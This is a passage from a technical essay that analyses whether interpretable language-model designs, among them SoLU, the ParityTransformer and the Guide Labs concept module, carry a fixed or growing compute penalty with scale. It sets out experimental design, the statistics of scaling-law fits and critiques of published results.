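Elhage and colleagues then added a normalisation step after SoLU to rescale the layer's values to a standard size, which removed the penalty. From 10 million to 50 billion parameters, SoLU models performed as well as ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, with no clear trend. Based on the loss curves alone, one would conclude that this interpretability did not worsen performance at any scale.

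Elhage and colleagues suspected that the normalisation was reintroducing superposition. If SoLU shrinks a spread-out signal to a quarter of its size, a step that rescales the whole layer can restore it. Small values that looked negligible to a person reading the neurons could therefore still carry information to the rest of the network. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. This result fits the explanation, though the check was informal and not blinded.

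SoLU's interpretability gain also shrank at the largest size. Human raters, who did not know which model a neuron came from, spent a minute or two looking for one theme in the text that activated it most. In models of up to 40 layers, they found one for about 60 percent of SoLU neurons and 35 percent of ordinary ones. At 64 layers, they found one for 42 and 33 percent. Elhage and colleagues point out that large models may have subtler neurons that take longer to understand. But by this measure interpretability (I) fell while the compute multiple (m) stayed at about 1, so the constant m is not evidence that a fixed level of interpretability requires a fixed multiple of compute. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the measure itself, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it responds strongly and several others when it responds weakly.

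An unconstrained path is sometimes justified. Gao and colleagues gave their sparse models a dense table that adjusts each prediction according to the previous token alone. The table lowers the loss and is easy to interpret, because it only records which tokens tend to follow which. It also frees the sparse weights from memorising those pairs. The table has about 4.2 million entries with their vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, but would have 2.5 billion with a vocabulary of 50,000, so even a harmless exception needs a rule for how it may grow. The concept module of Madsen and colleagues has a remainder that carries whatever the named concepts miss. This remainder needs such a rule even more, because its contents have no simple interpretation.

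### What to fix before any training run

1. Choose the interpretability measure and the level that every model must reach, such as an average circuit of at most 100 connections on a named set of tasks. State the level in absolute terms. "Sixteen times smaller than in the baseline" is a moving target if the baseline's circuits grow.
2. Decide which settings may change with size in order to stay at that level. At each size, train models at several strengths of the constraint and interpolate to the target, because no single setting is likely to hit it everywhere.
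3. Measure interpretability on the same finished models that supply the losses. Longer training can lower the loss and enlarge the circuits at once.
4. List every path around the constraint, including normalisation steps, dense tables and remainders. Set a limit on each path's size, and at every scale record how much the loss rises without it.
5. Include tasks on which the explanation ought to fail. If pruning finds a neat circuit for a nonsense task, or the circuit breaks on inputs that the full model handles, the score is not measuring the model's own computation.
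6. Keep the same judges throughout, whether they are people or a particular version of a language model, and don't tell them which model they are looking at.
7. Add a second measure that the design does not directly optimise, and decide in advance what to do if the two disagree. In Gao and colleagues' models, allowing more nonzero weights made circuits larger but made it easier to treat each neuron as simply on or off, so one measure got worse as the other improved.

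## Which training runs would tell the two penalties apart

To find out whether m changes with scale at a fixed level of interpretability, researchers need to train two families of models, one constrained and one unconstrained, each at several compute budgets. The best templates come from research comparing the efficiency of architectures. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol for testing any proposed change to a language model against a baseline. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) uses nearly this design to study looped transformers, which pass each token through the same block of layers several times.

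### The same data and equally good tuning

Researchers should train both families on the same tokens in the same order and measure both losses on the same held-out text. Otherwise the losses aren't comparable. Sharing the data also removes some noise from m, because an unusually easy held-out sample lowers both losses and most of the error cancels.

Tuning, the choice of settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the batch size (how much text each step uses), is harder to equalise. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) re-tested training algorithms that their inventors had reported to be up to twice as fast as the standard one. Correcting the learning rate alone doubled the training speed of a baseline recipe that many of the original comparisons had used. Against a well-tuned baseline, no algorithm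 was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A baseline that badly tuned would make a constrained model's m look half as large as it is.

A tuning error of the same size at every scale shifts m up or down without changing its trend, but tuning errors tend to be largest in small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen settings. They saw no scaling law with 4 settings per size. It was visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

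The smallest models will be the worst tuned if every model gets the same number of tuning attempts. If the constrained family is also harder to tune, as seems likely for an unfamiliar design, its small models will look worse than they should. Its fitted curve will then be too steep, and a diverging penalty can look like a fixed multiple. For example, if poor tuning raises the reducible loss by 2 percent at the bottom of a range of 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the excess shrinks steadily to zero at the top, the fitted exponent b' rises by about 0.006.

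Equal tuning effort should therefore mean tuning both families equally close to their best loss, even if one needs more tries. A workable rule is to keep searching in each family until doubling the number of tries barely lowers the loss. Wang and colleagues offer three levels of effort: copy the baseline's settings, search again for the best model size, or also re-tune the learning rate and batch size at every size. Copying is reasonable for a minor change, but a model with a sparse bottleneck needs the third level. Formulas can't replace that search, because Wang and colleagues' predicted learning rates were off by 23 to 35 percent, even though they could predict losses to within about 0.3 percent on average.

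Every run in the comparison should also finish its learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss drops as they do. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two algorithms can cross several times during this phase, so comparing half-finished runs may rank the algorithms in the wrong order.

### Slices, seeds and loss levels

Researchers train models of several sizes at each compute budget, giving the smaller ones more text so that every run uses the same number of operations. The runs at one budget form an isoFLOP slice. Their losses form a rough parabola when plotted against the logarithm of model size, and its lowest point lies on the compute-optimal frontier. Wang and colleagues use four to six sizes at each of five budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 operations.

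Each family needs its own slices because the best size may differ between families. Schwethelm and colleagues found that looped models do best when they are wider than ordinary ones and train on less text.

Using the same compute budgets for both families makes the comparison easy to check, but the ranges of loss they reach overlap only partly. Suppose both families have slices from 10^18.5 to 10^20 operations and m is 5. The constrained models then reach the losses that the baseline reaches between 10^17.8 and 10^19.3 operations, so the overlap covers only 0.8 orders of magnitude of baseline compute. If m is above about 32, there is no overlap, and any estimate of m relies on extrapolation. Adding slices at smaller budgets for the baseline and, where funding allows, at larger budgets for the constrained family solves this.

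Some runs need repeating with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) used one seed for all its pretraining runs, with one run for each combination of model size and text. This saves compute but makes it impossible to tell a lucky start from a better design. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) trained every model five times and averaged the predictions. Averaging five runs cuts the random error by a factor of about 2.2. Repeating only the best size in each slice would give most of the benefit.

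The last step is to calculate m at several losses that both families reach, by dividing the compute the interpretable family needs by the compute the baseline needs. On a log-log plot of m against the baseline's compute, a fixed multiple gives a flat line, and a worse exponent gives a rising line with slope b/b' − 1. This doesn't require an estimate of E as long as the losses lie within the measured range.

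The rise in m can be small. If b is 0.15 and b' is 0.139, and m is 5 at 10^20 operations, then m is 4.2 at 10^19. A 1 percent error in each reducible loss causes an error of about 9 percent in each reading of m (√2 × 1% ÷ 0.15), so two readings aren't enough to reliably tell 4.2 from 5.

### A held-out pair of large runs

A curve that fits the slices well can still fail beyond them, so researchers should set aside one large run of each family and write down what each hypothesis predicts before training the models. Wang and colleagues froze their fitted laws and then trained four models at 2 to 10 times their largest budget. All four predicted losses were within 0.5 percent of the measured ones. Errors rose to as much as 1.7 percent on models trained on about 130 tokens per parameter instead of the usual 9 to 13. A held-out run should therefore stay close to the frontier, because otherwise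 a prediction error may only reflect an unusual split between model size and training text.

Schwethelm and colleagues trained their held-out pair at about 20 times the largest budget in their slices. With four passes through the shared layers, the looped model had a loss 0.061 nats higher than the ordinary one, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 from the smaller runs. A steady gap in nats still means that the compute multiple m grows, because under their fitted law for ordinary models, 0.06 nats corresponds to an m of roughly 1.8 at the largest slice budget and 2.3 at the held-out budget.

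A sharper test gives the constrained model m times the baseline's compute, using the m from the slices. If the penalty is a fixed multiple, the two losses should match. In the running example, where m is 5 at 10^20 operations, the baseline would get 2 × 10^21 operations and the constrained model 10^22. With b' = 0.12, the constrained model would be 0.060 nats worse, which is several times the noise. With b' = 0.139, it would be only 0.021 nats worse, while the two runs would contribute about 0.009 nats of noise and the estimate of m would add a similar error.

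### Operations, hours and tokens

For two models of the same size that reach the same loss, the different versions of m are related simply:

m in tokens = constrained model's tokens ÷ baseline's tokens

m in operations = m in tokens × ratio of operations per token

m in time = m in tokens × ratio of training time per token

Wen and colleagues compared token counts, which was fair because their training algorithms added less than 10 percent overhead to each step. The same comparison would be unfair for a constrained architecture that does extra computation on every token. Comparing parameter counts can be even more misleading. In Schwethelm and colleagues' experiment, a looped model with 410 million parameters performed as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but training it took as many operations as training an ordinary model with a billion parameters.

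Operations are the best basis for the trend, but the count has to include the operations that the interpretability constraint adds. Leaving them out lowers m by only a constant factor if they are a fixed share of the total, but it also changes the slope if their share shrinks as models grow. Researchers should still report hours, which determine the bill, and tokens, which matter separately if good text is scarce.

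### How small a difference the runs can detect

Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, derived the smallest difference in exponents that any method of analysis can detect in a given dataset. His examples are cities and mammals, but the algebra carries over. Take logarithms of the reducible loss:

ln(L − E) = ln A − b·ln C

This is a straight line with slope −b. If each point has an independent error σ, the standard error of the slope is

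SE(b) = σ / √S, where S = Σ(ln C − mean of ln C)²

S depends only on how far apart the budgets are. With a single budget it is zero, however precise the measurement.

Suppose each family has four slices, at 10^18.5, 10^19, 10^19.5 and 10^20 operations, with 1 percent noise in the reducible loss. That noise level is realistic, since Wang and colleagues' curves missed the best loss in each group of runs by an average of about 0.12 percent of the total loss, or roughly 0.4 percent of a reducible loss near 1 nat. Suppose also that we know E exactly.

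1. The slices lie 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 orders of magnitude from their mean. The squares add up to 1.25.
2. One order of magnitude is 2.303 in natural logarithms, so S = 1.25 × 2.303² = 6.63.
3. SE(b) = 0.01 / √6.63 = 0.0039.
4. Both exponents have this error, so their difference has a standard error of 0.0039 × √2 = 0.0055.
5. Two standard errors, a common threshold for detection, is 0.011.

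If b is 0.15, the experiment can therefore barely distinguish b' = 0.139 from an equal exponent. Over six more orders of magnitude, that difference multiplies m by

10^(6 × (0.15/0.139 − 1)) = 10^0.475 ≈ 3.0

So a study that finds equal exponents and an m of 5 can't rule out an m of 15 at the scale a funder cares about. The true m could also be lower, at about 2 if b' = 0.161. Even a true difference of exactly two standard errors would cross the detection threshold only half the time. For a study to detect it four times out of five, the difference has to be about 0.015, which multiplies m by nearly 5.

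If the same four slices span four orders of magnitude, from 10^16 to 10^20, the squares add up to 8.89, S is 47.1, and the detectable difference falls to 0.0041. That difference leaves m uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 after six more orders of magnitude.

Getting the same precision from the narrow range would take about seven repeats of every slice, because the error is inversely proportional to the width of the range but only to the square root of the number of repeats. Lourie and colleagues likewise recommend a few well-separated sizes over many close ones. Widening the range downwards takes the least compute, since a run at 10^16 operations uses a ten-thousandth as much as one at 10^20. But the smallest models are also the hardest to tune, and a constraint's overhead may be largest there. Widening the range upwards by 2.5 orders of magnitude avoids both problems, but the largest runs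 then need about 300 times as much compute. The held-out pair, at 20 times the top budget, is a good compromise. Adding it to the narrow fit after it has served as a test nearly halves the detectable difference, to 0.0057.

These figures assume that errors at different budgets are independent, but a gradual drift in tuning quality would make them correlated. In Kirkley's data on American cities, deviations from the scaling law persisted for decades, and treating them as independent overstated the precision by a factor of 6.

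An unknown E makes matters much worse. Over a short range, raising the floor and the exponent together leaves the curve almost unchanged, so the data can't say which is right. The same calculation with E as an extra unknown, and m near 5, gives these detectable differences in the exponent:

| Range of the four slices | E known | One E for both families, estimated | Separate E for each family, estimated |
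|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 orders of magnitude | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.021 |

With a shared floor and a narrow range, the uncertainty in m after six more orders of magnitude rises from a factor of 3 to nearly 9. With separate floors, the narrow-range experiment is nearly useless because the smallest difference it can detect is almost as large as the exponent itself. The wide-range experiment works well with a shared floor.

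Published data show the same problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the usual scaling law in model size and training text to four sets of training runs from earlier work. They then looked for other curves that fitted each set at least as well as the standard procedure's. At 300 times the largest training budget, the curves' estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. But in a synthetic example, estimates from two curves with fitting errors within 1 percent of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75.

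This ambiguity can change which design is predicted to win. Lourie and colleagues compared placing a transformer's normalisation step before each sub-layer with placing it after. Placing it before was better at the sizes they trained. The fitted curves predicted that placing it after would eventually win if each design had its own floor, but that placing it before would stay ahead if they shared one. A funder deciding whether the interpretability penalty is a fixed multiple or diverges could face the same disagreement, and the choice of formula would settle it by assumption.

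### The ParityTransformer

The ParityTransformer is a useful test case because Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) measured its penalty at two sizes in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. The model has a sparse bottleneck before the feedforward part of every layer, which rewrites the layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a fixed dictionary. In the two-level version, 48 of more than 32,000 directions are active for each token. The feedforward part receives only this combination, so it can't use a feature that the combination leaves out. Attention still receives the unconstrained activity.

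Large dictionaries are normally slow because the chip must keep fetching directions from memory. Mack and colleagues compute most directions as they are needed. Each direction has a number, and the sign of each coordinate depends on whether a chosen subset of that number's binary digits contains an odd or even count of ones. They prove that any two directions are nearly perpendicular. To avoid checking the whole dictionary, the model first picks 16 coarse directions and then scores only the finer ones linked to them.

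Mack and colleagues trained ordinary models to about the same loss and compared the costs:

| | About 205M parameters | 1.3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token ratio | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Training time per token, two-level version | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Product (m in time) | 13.8 | 8.2 |

Their own estimate is that the design takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train at the 1.3-billion-parameter scale, though the upper end of that range matches the product for the smaller model. Either way, it is far below the estimate for OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. A conventional sparse layer with a learned dictionary of the same size would have multiplied the training time per token by 4.62 in the small model and 3.15 in the large one.

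The large baseline used about nine times the compute of the small one, and m fell by 41 percent. Two points are too few to show whether m follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, levels off, or fell because of a difference in how Mack and colleagues trained the models. If the straight line held, m would reach 1 at about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, after which interpretability would require no extra compute.

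Part of the fall in m comes from an overhead that shrinks as width grows. When the width doubled, the extra time per token dropped from 47 to 22 percent, and from 106 to 55 percent in the three-level version. The overhead of the Guide Labs concept module shrinks with width in the same way. Removing the remaining 22 percent of extra time would lower m only from 8.2 to 6.7, so any further improvement has to come from the token ratio.

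The token ratio depends on four runs that differ in more than size:

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Learning-rate schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 205M | 2.13 billion | 10 | Stopped early (10 billion planned) |
| ParityTransformer, 203M | 20 billion | 99 | Finished |
| Ordinary, 1.3B | 3.0 billion | 2.3 | Finished |
| ParityTransformer, 1.3B | 20 billion | 15 | Finished |

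The main concern is the large baseline, which had only 2.3 training tokens per parameter. Wen and colleagues use 20 tokens per parameter as the compute-optimal amount, and Wang and colleagues' near-optimal runs, which used the same training algorithm as the ParityTransformer for most weights, had 9 to 13. The large baseline is therefore much too big for its text. A smaller ordinary model with more text would have reached the same loss with less compute, so the true m at this size is higher than 8.2. The small ParityTransformer, at 99 tokens per parameter, is probably too small for its text. A larger one could have reached the same loss with less compute, so m at that size is probably below 13.8. Both errors make the design look as if it improves with scale.

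We can roughly estimate these errors from the law that Schwethelm and colleagues fitted to ordinary transformers on text from the same collection. Under that law, the large baseline used about 1.2 times the compute it needed. If the same trade-off between model size and amount of text holds for the ParityTransformer, the small ParityTransformer used about 1.4 times what it needed. Correcting for both changes m to about 9.9 at the small size and 9.8 at the large one, which removes the trend.

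That doesn't establish a fixed multiple, because another error works in the opposite direction. Mack and colleagues stopped the small baseline about a fifth of the way through its schedule, before its learning rate had begun to fall. They had first done the same with a large baseline, which needed 6.82 billion tokens to get close to the ParityTransformer's loss. They then replaced it with one that finished its schedule, which needed 3.0 billion. If finishing the schedule helped the small baseline as much, the token ratio at that size would be about 21 instead of 9.4, and m would again fall steeply with scale.

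The losses don't match exactly. The small two-level ParityTransformer ended 0.023 nats worse than its baseline and the large one 0.020 nats better, so an exact match would raise the compute multiple m at the small size and lower it at the large one. The three-level version matched the small baseline almost perfectly, but it trained more slowly, which puts m at about 19. Mack and colleagues ran most of their interpretability tests on a large model with extra training objectives and a higher loss (2.842 against 2.808). The multiple of 8.2 is therefore for a slightly different model from the one whose features they examined.

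A proper test would be affordable. Mack and colleagues put the cost of training the large ParityTransformer at about $640 for roughly 1.6 × 10^20 operations. Wang and colleagues' full search covers five model sizes at each of five compute budgets up to 10^20 operations, with sixteen combinations of learning rate and batch size for each size at each budget. At the same price per operation, that search would cost about $47,000 for the ParityTransformer family and less for the baseline. A held-out ParityTransformer at ten times the top budget would add about $4,000.

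## Fitting the curves and reading the exponents

The training runs give losses at known compute budgets for each family. A good way to work out which kind of penalty produced those losses is to write each hypothesis as a formula, fit both, and see which better predicts runs left out of the fit.

Under a fixed multiple, a constrained model performs like a baseline with 1/m of its compute:

baseline: L = E + A·C^(−b)

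constrained: L = E + A·(C/m)^(−b)

The unknowns are E, A, b and m, so this fit estimates m directly. Under a diverging penalty, the second line becomes L = E + A'·C^(−b'), which replaces m with A' and b' and brings the total to five unknowns. Giving each family its own floor adds one more unknown to either version.

| | One floor | A floor for each family |
|---|---|---|
| Same exponent | 4 unknowns: m is constant | 5 unknowns: m eventually goes to infinity or zero |
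| Separate exponents | 5 unknowns: m follows a power law | 6 unknowns: m can follow almost any trend |

Four slices per family give eight frontier losses, so a fit with a separate floor for each family, which has six unknowns, will match nearly any data. A shared floor is the sensible default because both families predict the same text. Researchers should still try separate floors, and if that changes the answer, they should say that the question can't be settled with this data.

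Separate exponents always fit at least as well as a fixed multiple, because they include the fixed multiple as a special case. So the comparison has to use runs left out of the fit. Researchers can drop the largest budget from both families, fit the rest, predict the losses at the dropped budget, and then repeat without the two largest budgets. Dropping runs at random is a weaker test, because most of the dropped runs would fall between budgets still in the fit. Scoring the predicted m along with the two losses also helps, because errors in the same direction partly cancel in m.

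### How the floor changes the exponent

Many papers plot total loss against compute on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line, with no floor. The steepness of that line is not b. At a loss of L it is

apparent exponent = b·(1 − E/L)

because only the reducible share of the loss, 1 − E/L, is falling. Every assumed floor therefore implies a different b.

The baseline from the earlier examples has b = 0.15 and a reducible loss of 1 nat at 10^20 operations. If its floor E is 1.9 nats, its apparent exponent between 10^19 and 10^20 operations is about 0.058. Assuming a floor of 1.5 nats would give an estimate of 0.112 for b, and assuming 2.2 would give 0.20. The curve with the floor of 1.5 stays within about 0.005 nats of the true one over that range, which is less than the noise in a typical run. At 10^26 operations, it gives a loss of 1.80, but the true value is 2.03.

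Leaving out the floor also distorts the comparison between families. Suppose the constrained model needs exactly five times the baseline's compute at every scale. Its loss is higher, so a larger share of that loss is reducible, and a fit without a floor gives it an exponent of 0.067, against 0.058 for the baseline. Those exponents would imply that m falls by 26 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, even though it is fixed at five.

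For the same reason, the penalty can grow with compute even when the lines for total loss are parallel. For example, a baseline with a loss of 3.1 nats and a constrained model with a loss of 3.3 may have equal apparent exponents. If the floor is 1.9 and the baseline's true exponent is 0.15, the constrained model's true exponent is about 0.137, and m grows by about 25 percent with each tenfold increase in compute.

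### Lessons from earlier fits

The best-known fitting error in this field concerns DeepMind's Chinchilla law, which has one term for the number of parameters, N, and one for the number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

DeepMind published a data exponent, β, of 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from DeepMind's plots, refitted the law and got 0.37. They found that DeepMind's optimiser had stopped before it reached the best fit, and that rounding the published values had also added bias. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, when DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. Unlike the original fit, the refitted law agreed with DeepMind's two other methods of estimating the best split between model size and text.

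On the compute-optimal frontier, the scaling exponent b equals α·β/(α + β). With the published α of 0.34, correcting β alone raises b from 0.154 to 0.177. That change is twice the smallest difference the four-slice experiment in the previous section could detect, even though both values come from the same training runs. If a researcher fitted the baseline correctly but repeated the original error on the constrained model, m would appear to grow about eightfold over six orders of magnitude of compute.

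The usual search for the best fit is unreliable. It starts a local optimiser from a grid of initial values and keeps the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that with 3,125 starting points, the fitting error was 2 to 180 percent above the lowest possible value on four real data sets. On one of them, a grid of 32 starting points did better. Their alternative divides the space of possible parameter values into boxes and discards any box that can't contain a better fit than the best found so far. It can guarantee a nearly optimal fit and calculate the range of predictions from all nearly optimal fits. A study of interpretability could report m the same way, as the lowest and highest values at the target scale among those fits.

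The fitted coefficients also depend on which combinations of model size and amount of training text the runs cover. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* fitted the Chinchilla law to two sets of runs on Wikipedia text. The fitted coefficient on model size was 4.26 million in the set where model size and amount of text grew together, and 239 in the set where they varied separately. If the two families' runs cover different combinations, part of the difference between their fitted curves may come from that. Mlodozeniec and Frei also point to work showing that the parabola fitted to an isoFLOP slice is biased when the slice is wide or off-centre.

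Even a correct fit may extrapolate badly. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, measured an image model's error rate on a recognition task as its training data grew. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the results up to 500 million examples almost equally well. The best fit had an exponent of 0.24, but the curve with an exponent of 0.40 best predicted the error rate at one to two billion examples. That difference of 0.16 is about as large as the exponent of a typical compute scaling law.

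Alabdulmohsin and colleagues concluded that researchers should judge a scaling law by how well it predicts larger runs. On five language models, removing the floor from one of the formulas they tested made its extrapolation error 9 to 25 times as large. In *Skaling* (2026), two versions of the Chinchilla law fit the same data equally well, each with an R² of 0.995, but their errors on the most distant runs were 2.46 and 0.79.

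### The Guide Labs concept module

The Guide Labs study by Madsen and colleagues is the most direct test so far of whether an interpretability penalty grows with scale. Guide Labs sells interpretable models, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, though the paper discloses several problems in training.

In an ordinary language model, the last layer produces a list of numbers for each token, and a linear output step turns it into a prediction. The Guide Labs module divides that list into three parts:

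- The known path scores 33,732 named concepts. Each concept has its own direction, and the path adds these up in proportion to their scores.
- The unknown path does the same with 101,196 directions that have no names. Training pushes it to supply whatever the named concepts leave out.
- The residual is whatever remains.

Because the output step is linear, every prediction splits exactly into contributions from the three parts.

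The three parts always add up to the original list, so the module doesn't limit what the finished model can compute. It constrains the model only during training, which randomly blanks out 30 percent of the residual, rewards the model for recognising the right concepts, and at first often replaces the model's own concept scores with the correct ones. The layers below the module are structurally unconstrained and may contain as much superposition as those of any other transformer. The module therefore makes only the last step of the computation readable, whereas a weight-sparse transformer is meant to make much more of it readable, so we should expect a smaller penalty.

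When Madsen and colleagues removed the residual from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test that involves choosing the most plausible of four continuations, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. Guessing would score 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. All the concept models in the scaling study have the residual.

The study covers two kinds of model, each with and without the module, which makes four families. One kind predicts the next token. The other is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and can generate several at once. The baselines have slices at 6 × 10^18, 10^19, 3 × 10^19 and 10^20 operations, and the concept models at 10^19, 3 × 10^19, 1.1 × 10^20 and about 3 × 10^20. Each slice has four to six model sizes. All runs of the same kind used the same data, and Madsen and colleagues trained every run to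 the end of its learning-rate schedule, which is more careful than most such comparisons.

Every model, from 10 million parameters to several billion, used the same peak learning rate and batch size, so the small models may be badly tuned. The paper describes the range as three orders of magnitude, but the slices cover only 1.2 for the baselines and 1.5 for the concept models.

### What the Guide Labs exponents mean

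Madsen and colleagues report these values, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

| Family | Loss exponent | Irreducible loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token baseline | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.857 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.193 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion baseline | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.658 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.942 (0.14 to 2.47) |

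They conclude that interpretability imposes a small, fixed offset and "not a scaling tax".

Taken literally, the exponents imply that m falls by 28 percent per tenfold increase in compute for the next-token pair, as mentioned earlier, and by about 45 percent for the diffusion pair, so they don't show a fixed offset. Madsen and colleagues instead attribute the steeper slopes to the fading overhead of the concept library.

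This explanation gets the direction right but accounts for only part of the fall in m. According to the paper's formula for compute, the module multiplies the operations per token by about 2.9 in the smallest model, 1.31 at 200 million parameters, 1.10 at 1.5 billion and 1.03 at 8 billion. But the smallest models are not on the frontier. With twenty training tokens per parameter, the best concept models would have roughly 200 million parameters at the lowest budget and 1.4 billion at the highest. Over that range, the falling overhead lowers m by about 11 percent per tenfold increase in compute, well short of 28 or 45 percent.

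Much of the rest may come from fitting the exponents without a floor. The table's exponents come from straight lines through the lowest loss in each slice, while its floors come from a separate fit to all the runs. The reported numbers are therefore apparent exponents, which are steeper for a model with a higher loss even when m is constant.

The combined size of the two effects can be estimated using the same baseline, with E = 1.9 and b = 0.15, and a concept model with the same floor and exponent, a permanent penalty of 4.3 times the compute, and the overhead above. Straight-line fits with no floor term, at the budgets Guide Labs used, give apparent exponents of 0.059 for the baseline and 0.067 for the concept model, close to the reported 0.060 and 0.070. The concept model's exponent falls within the reported interval for any permanent multiple from about 4 to 10.

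The next-token results are therefore roughly what a fixed multiple would produce, but the multiple in this example is large. It is unclear whether the real one is that large, because poorly tuned small models could also steepen the concept curve, in which case a smaller multiple would be enough. The results table doesn't give the prefactors or frontier losses needed to calculate m directly.

The same two effects don't fully explain the diffusion pair, whose exponents differ by 0.019. In the example, even a permanent multiple of ten adds only 0.013. A diffusion model's loss also depends heavily on how many tokens are masked. Madsen and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.120 for the diffusion baseline with 10 percent of the tokens masked, and 0.013 with 90 percent masked. Four ways of averaging over masking levels gave exponents from 0.039 to 0.071. Both members of the pair use the same average,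 so the comparison is fair, but a different average could have given a different gap.

The fitted floors add to the uncertainty. In both pairs the estimate is about 0.7 nats lower with the module, which can't be a real effect. The intervals overlap, though only barely for the next-token models, so the data don't rule out a shared floor. An earlier version of the paper gave the same estimates but much narrower intervals for the concept models, and the next-token pair's intervals didn't overlap. Madsen and colleagues fitted each family separately. Fitting each pair together, with one floor and an explicit term for the module's overhead, would test their explanation directly without new training.

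### The 8-billion-parameter check

Madsen and colleagues also used the small diffusion models with concepts to predict the loss of Steerling-8B, their full-size model of the same design. Training it took 7.6 × 10^22 operations, about 250 times the compute of the largest slice. The measured loss was 2.72 nats. The fit with a floor predicted 2.61, and the straight line without a floor predicted 2.25, which is another reason not to extrapolate from the apparent exponents.

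An error of 0.11 nats sounds small, but it's larger in compute:

1. The fitted floor is 1.942, so the predicted reducible loss is 0.668 and the measured one is 0.778. The ratio is 1.165.
2. The straight line puts the best loss of the small models at about 3.78 nats in the middle of their range, at 5.6 × 10^19 operations. A curve with this floor that passes through that point and the prediction for Steerling-8B has an exponent of about 0.14.
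3. The error in compute is 1.165^(1/0.14), or about 3.

So Steerling-8B used about three times the compute that the fit predicts for its loss. For the line without a floor, the same calculation gives a factor of about 14.

An error of a factor of three over such a long extrapolation is respectable for a scaling law. But the check covers only the concept models' curve, while m depends on the gap between that curve and the ordinary models' curve. If an ordinary diffusion model of the same size also needed three times its predicted compute, m would be what the fits imply, but if it matched its prediction, m would be three times as high. The scaling test includes no ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, so we can't tell which is true.

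Steerling-8B also differs from the small models in ways that could explain the error. The small models were trained only on real web text, while about 40 percent of the larger model's pretraining text was synthetic, and it was also trained on code, mathematics and academic papers. The share of text masked rose during its pretraining, which Madsen and colleagues later blamed for a decline in its knowledge scores. They then trained it on another 150 billion tokens with a different mixture and masking schedule. In total, it was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter. Under the rule of twenty, the same compute would have been used to train a model of about 25 billion parameters.

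The paper compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, and the others averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. This shows that a model with a concept module can be useful, but we can't use the comparison to estimate m. The other models differ in their data and training methods, and most of them predict the next token. We would also expect a model that used less compute to be weaker even if interpretability carried no penalty.

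### What the Guide Labs data support

The results are good evidence against a severe diverging penalty over the range of the slices. Suppose the true exponents were 0.12 for the concept models and 0.15 for the baseline, with m = 5 at 10^20 operations. Straight-line fits at the Guide Labs budgets would then give apparent exponents of about 0.05 for the concept models and 0.06 for the baseline. In both pairs, however, the concept models have the larger fitted exponent. A penalty that severe could be real only if something else, perhaps poor tuning, made the small concept models look much worse than they should.

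The data are much weaker evidence against a mildly worse exponent. A true exponent of 0.14, with a multiple of ten at 10^20 operations and the same fading overhead, gives an apparent exponent of 0.065, just outside the reported interval for the next-token concept models. Over six more orders of magnitude of compute, that difference in exponents would multiply m by 2.7.

Guide Labs had even weaker evidence for its earlier claim that interpretability is a "fixed tax". Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) made that claim in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* because the lines for models with and without the module were nearly parallel. They trained three sizes per family and fitted the lines without a floor. If the floor is real, parallel lines with a gap between them suggest a slightly worse exponent for the interpretable models. Their module also had no residual,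 so the result applies to a stricter design than the one in the later paper.

The larger models were also easier to understand on the measures Madsen and colleagues chose. As compute grew, the module detected the labelled concepts more accurately, the known and unknown paths overlapped less, and the concepts' directions matched their names better. The module's share of each prediction also rose, leaving less to the residual. This suggests that if interpretability were held fixed, the penalty would, if anything, fall with scale.

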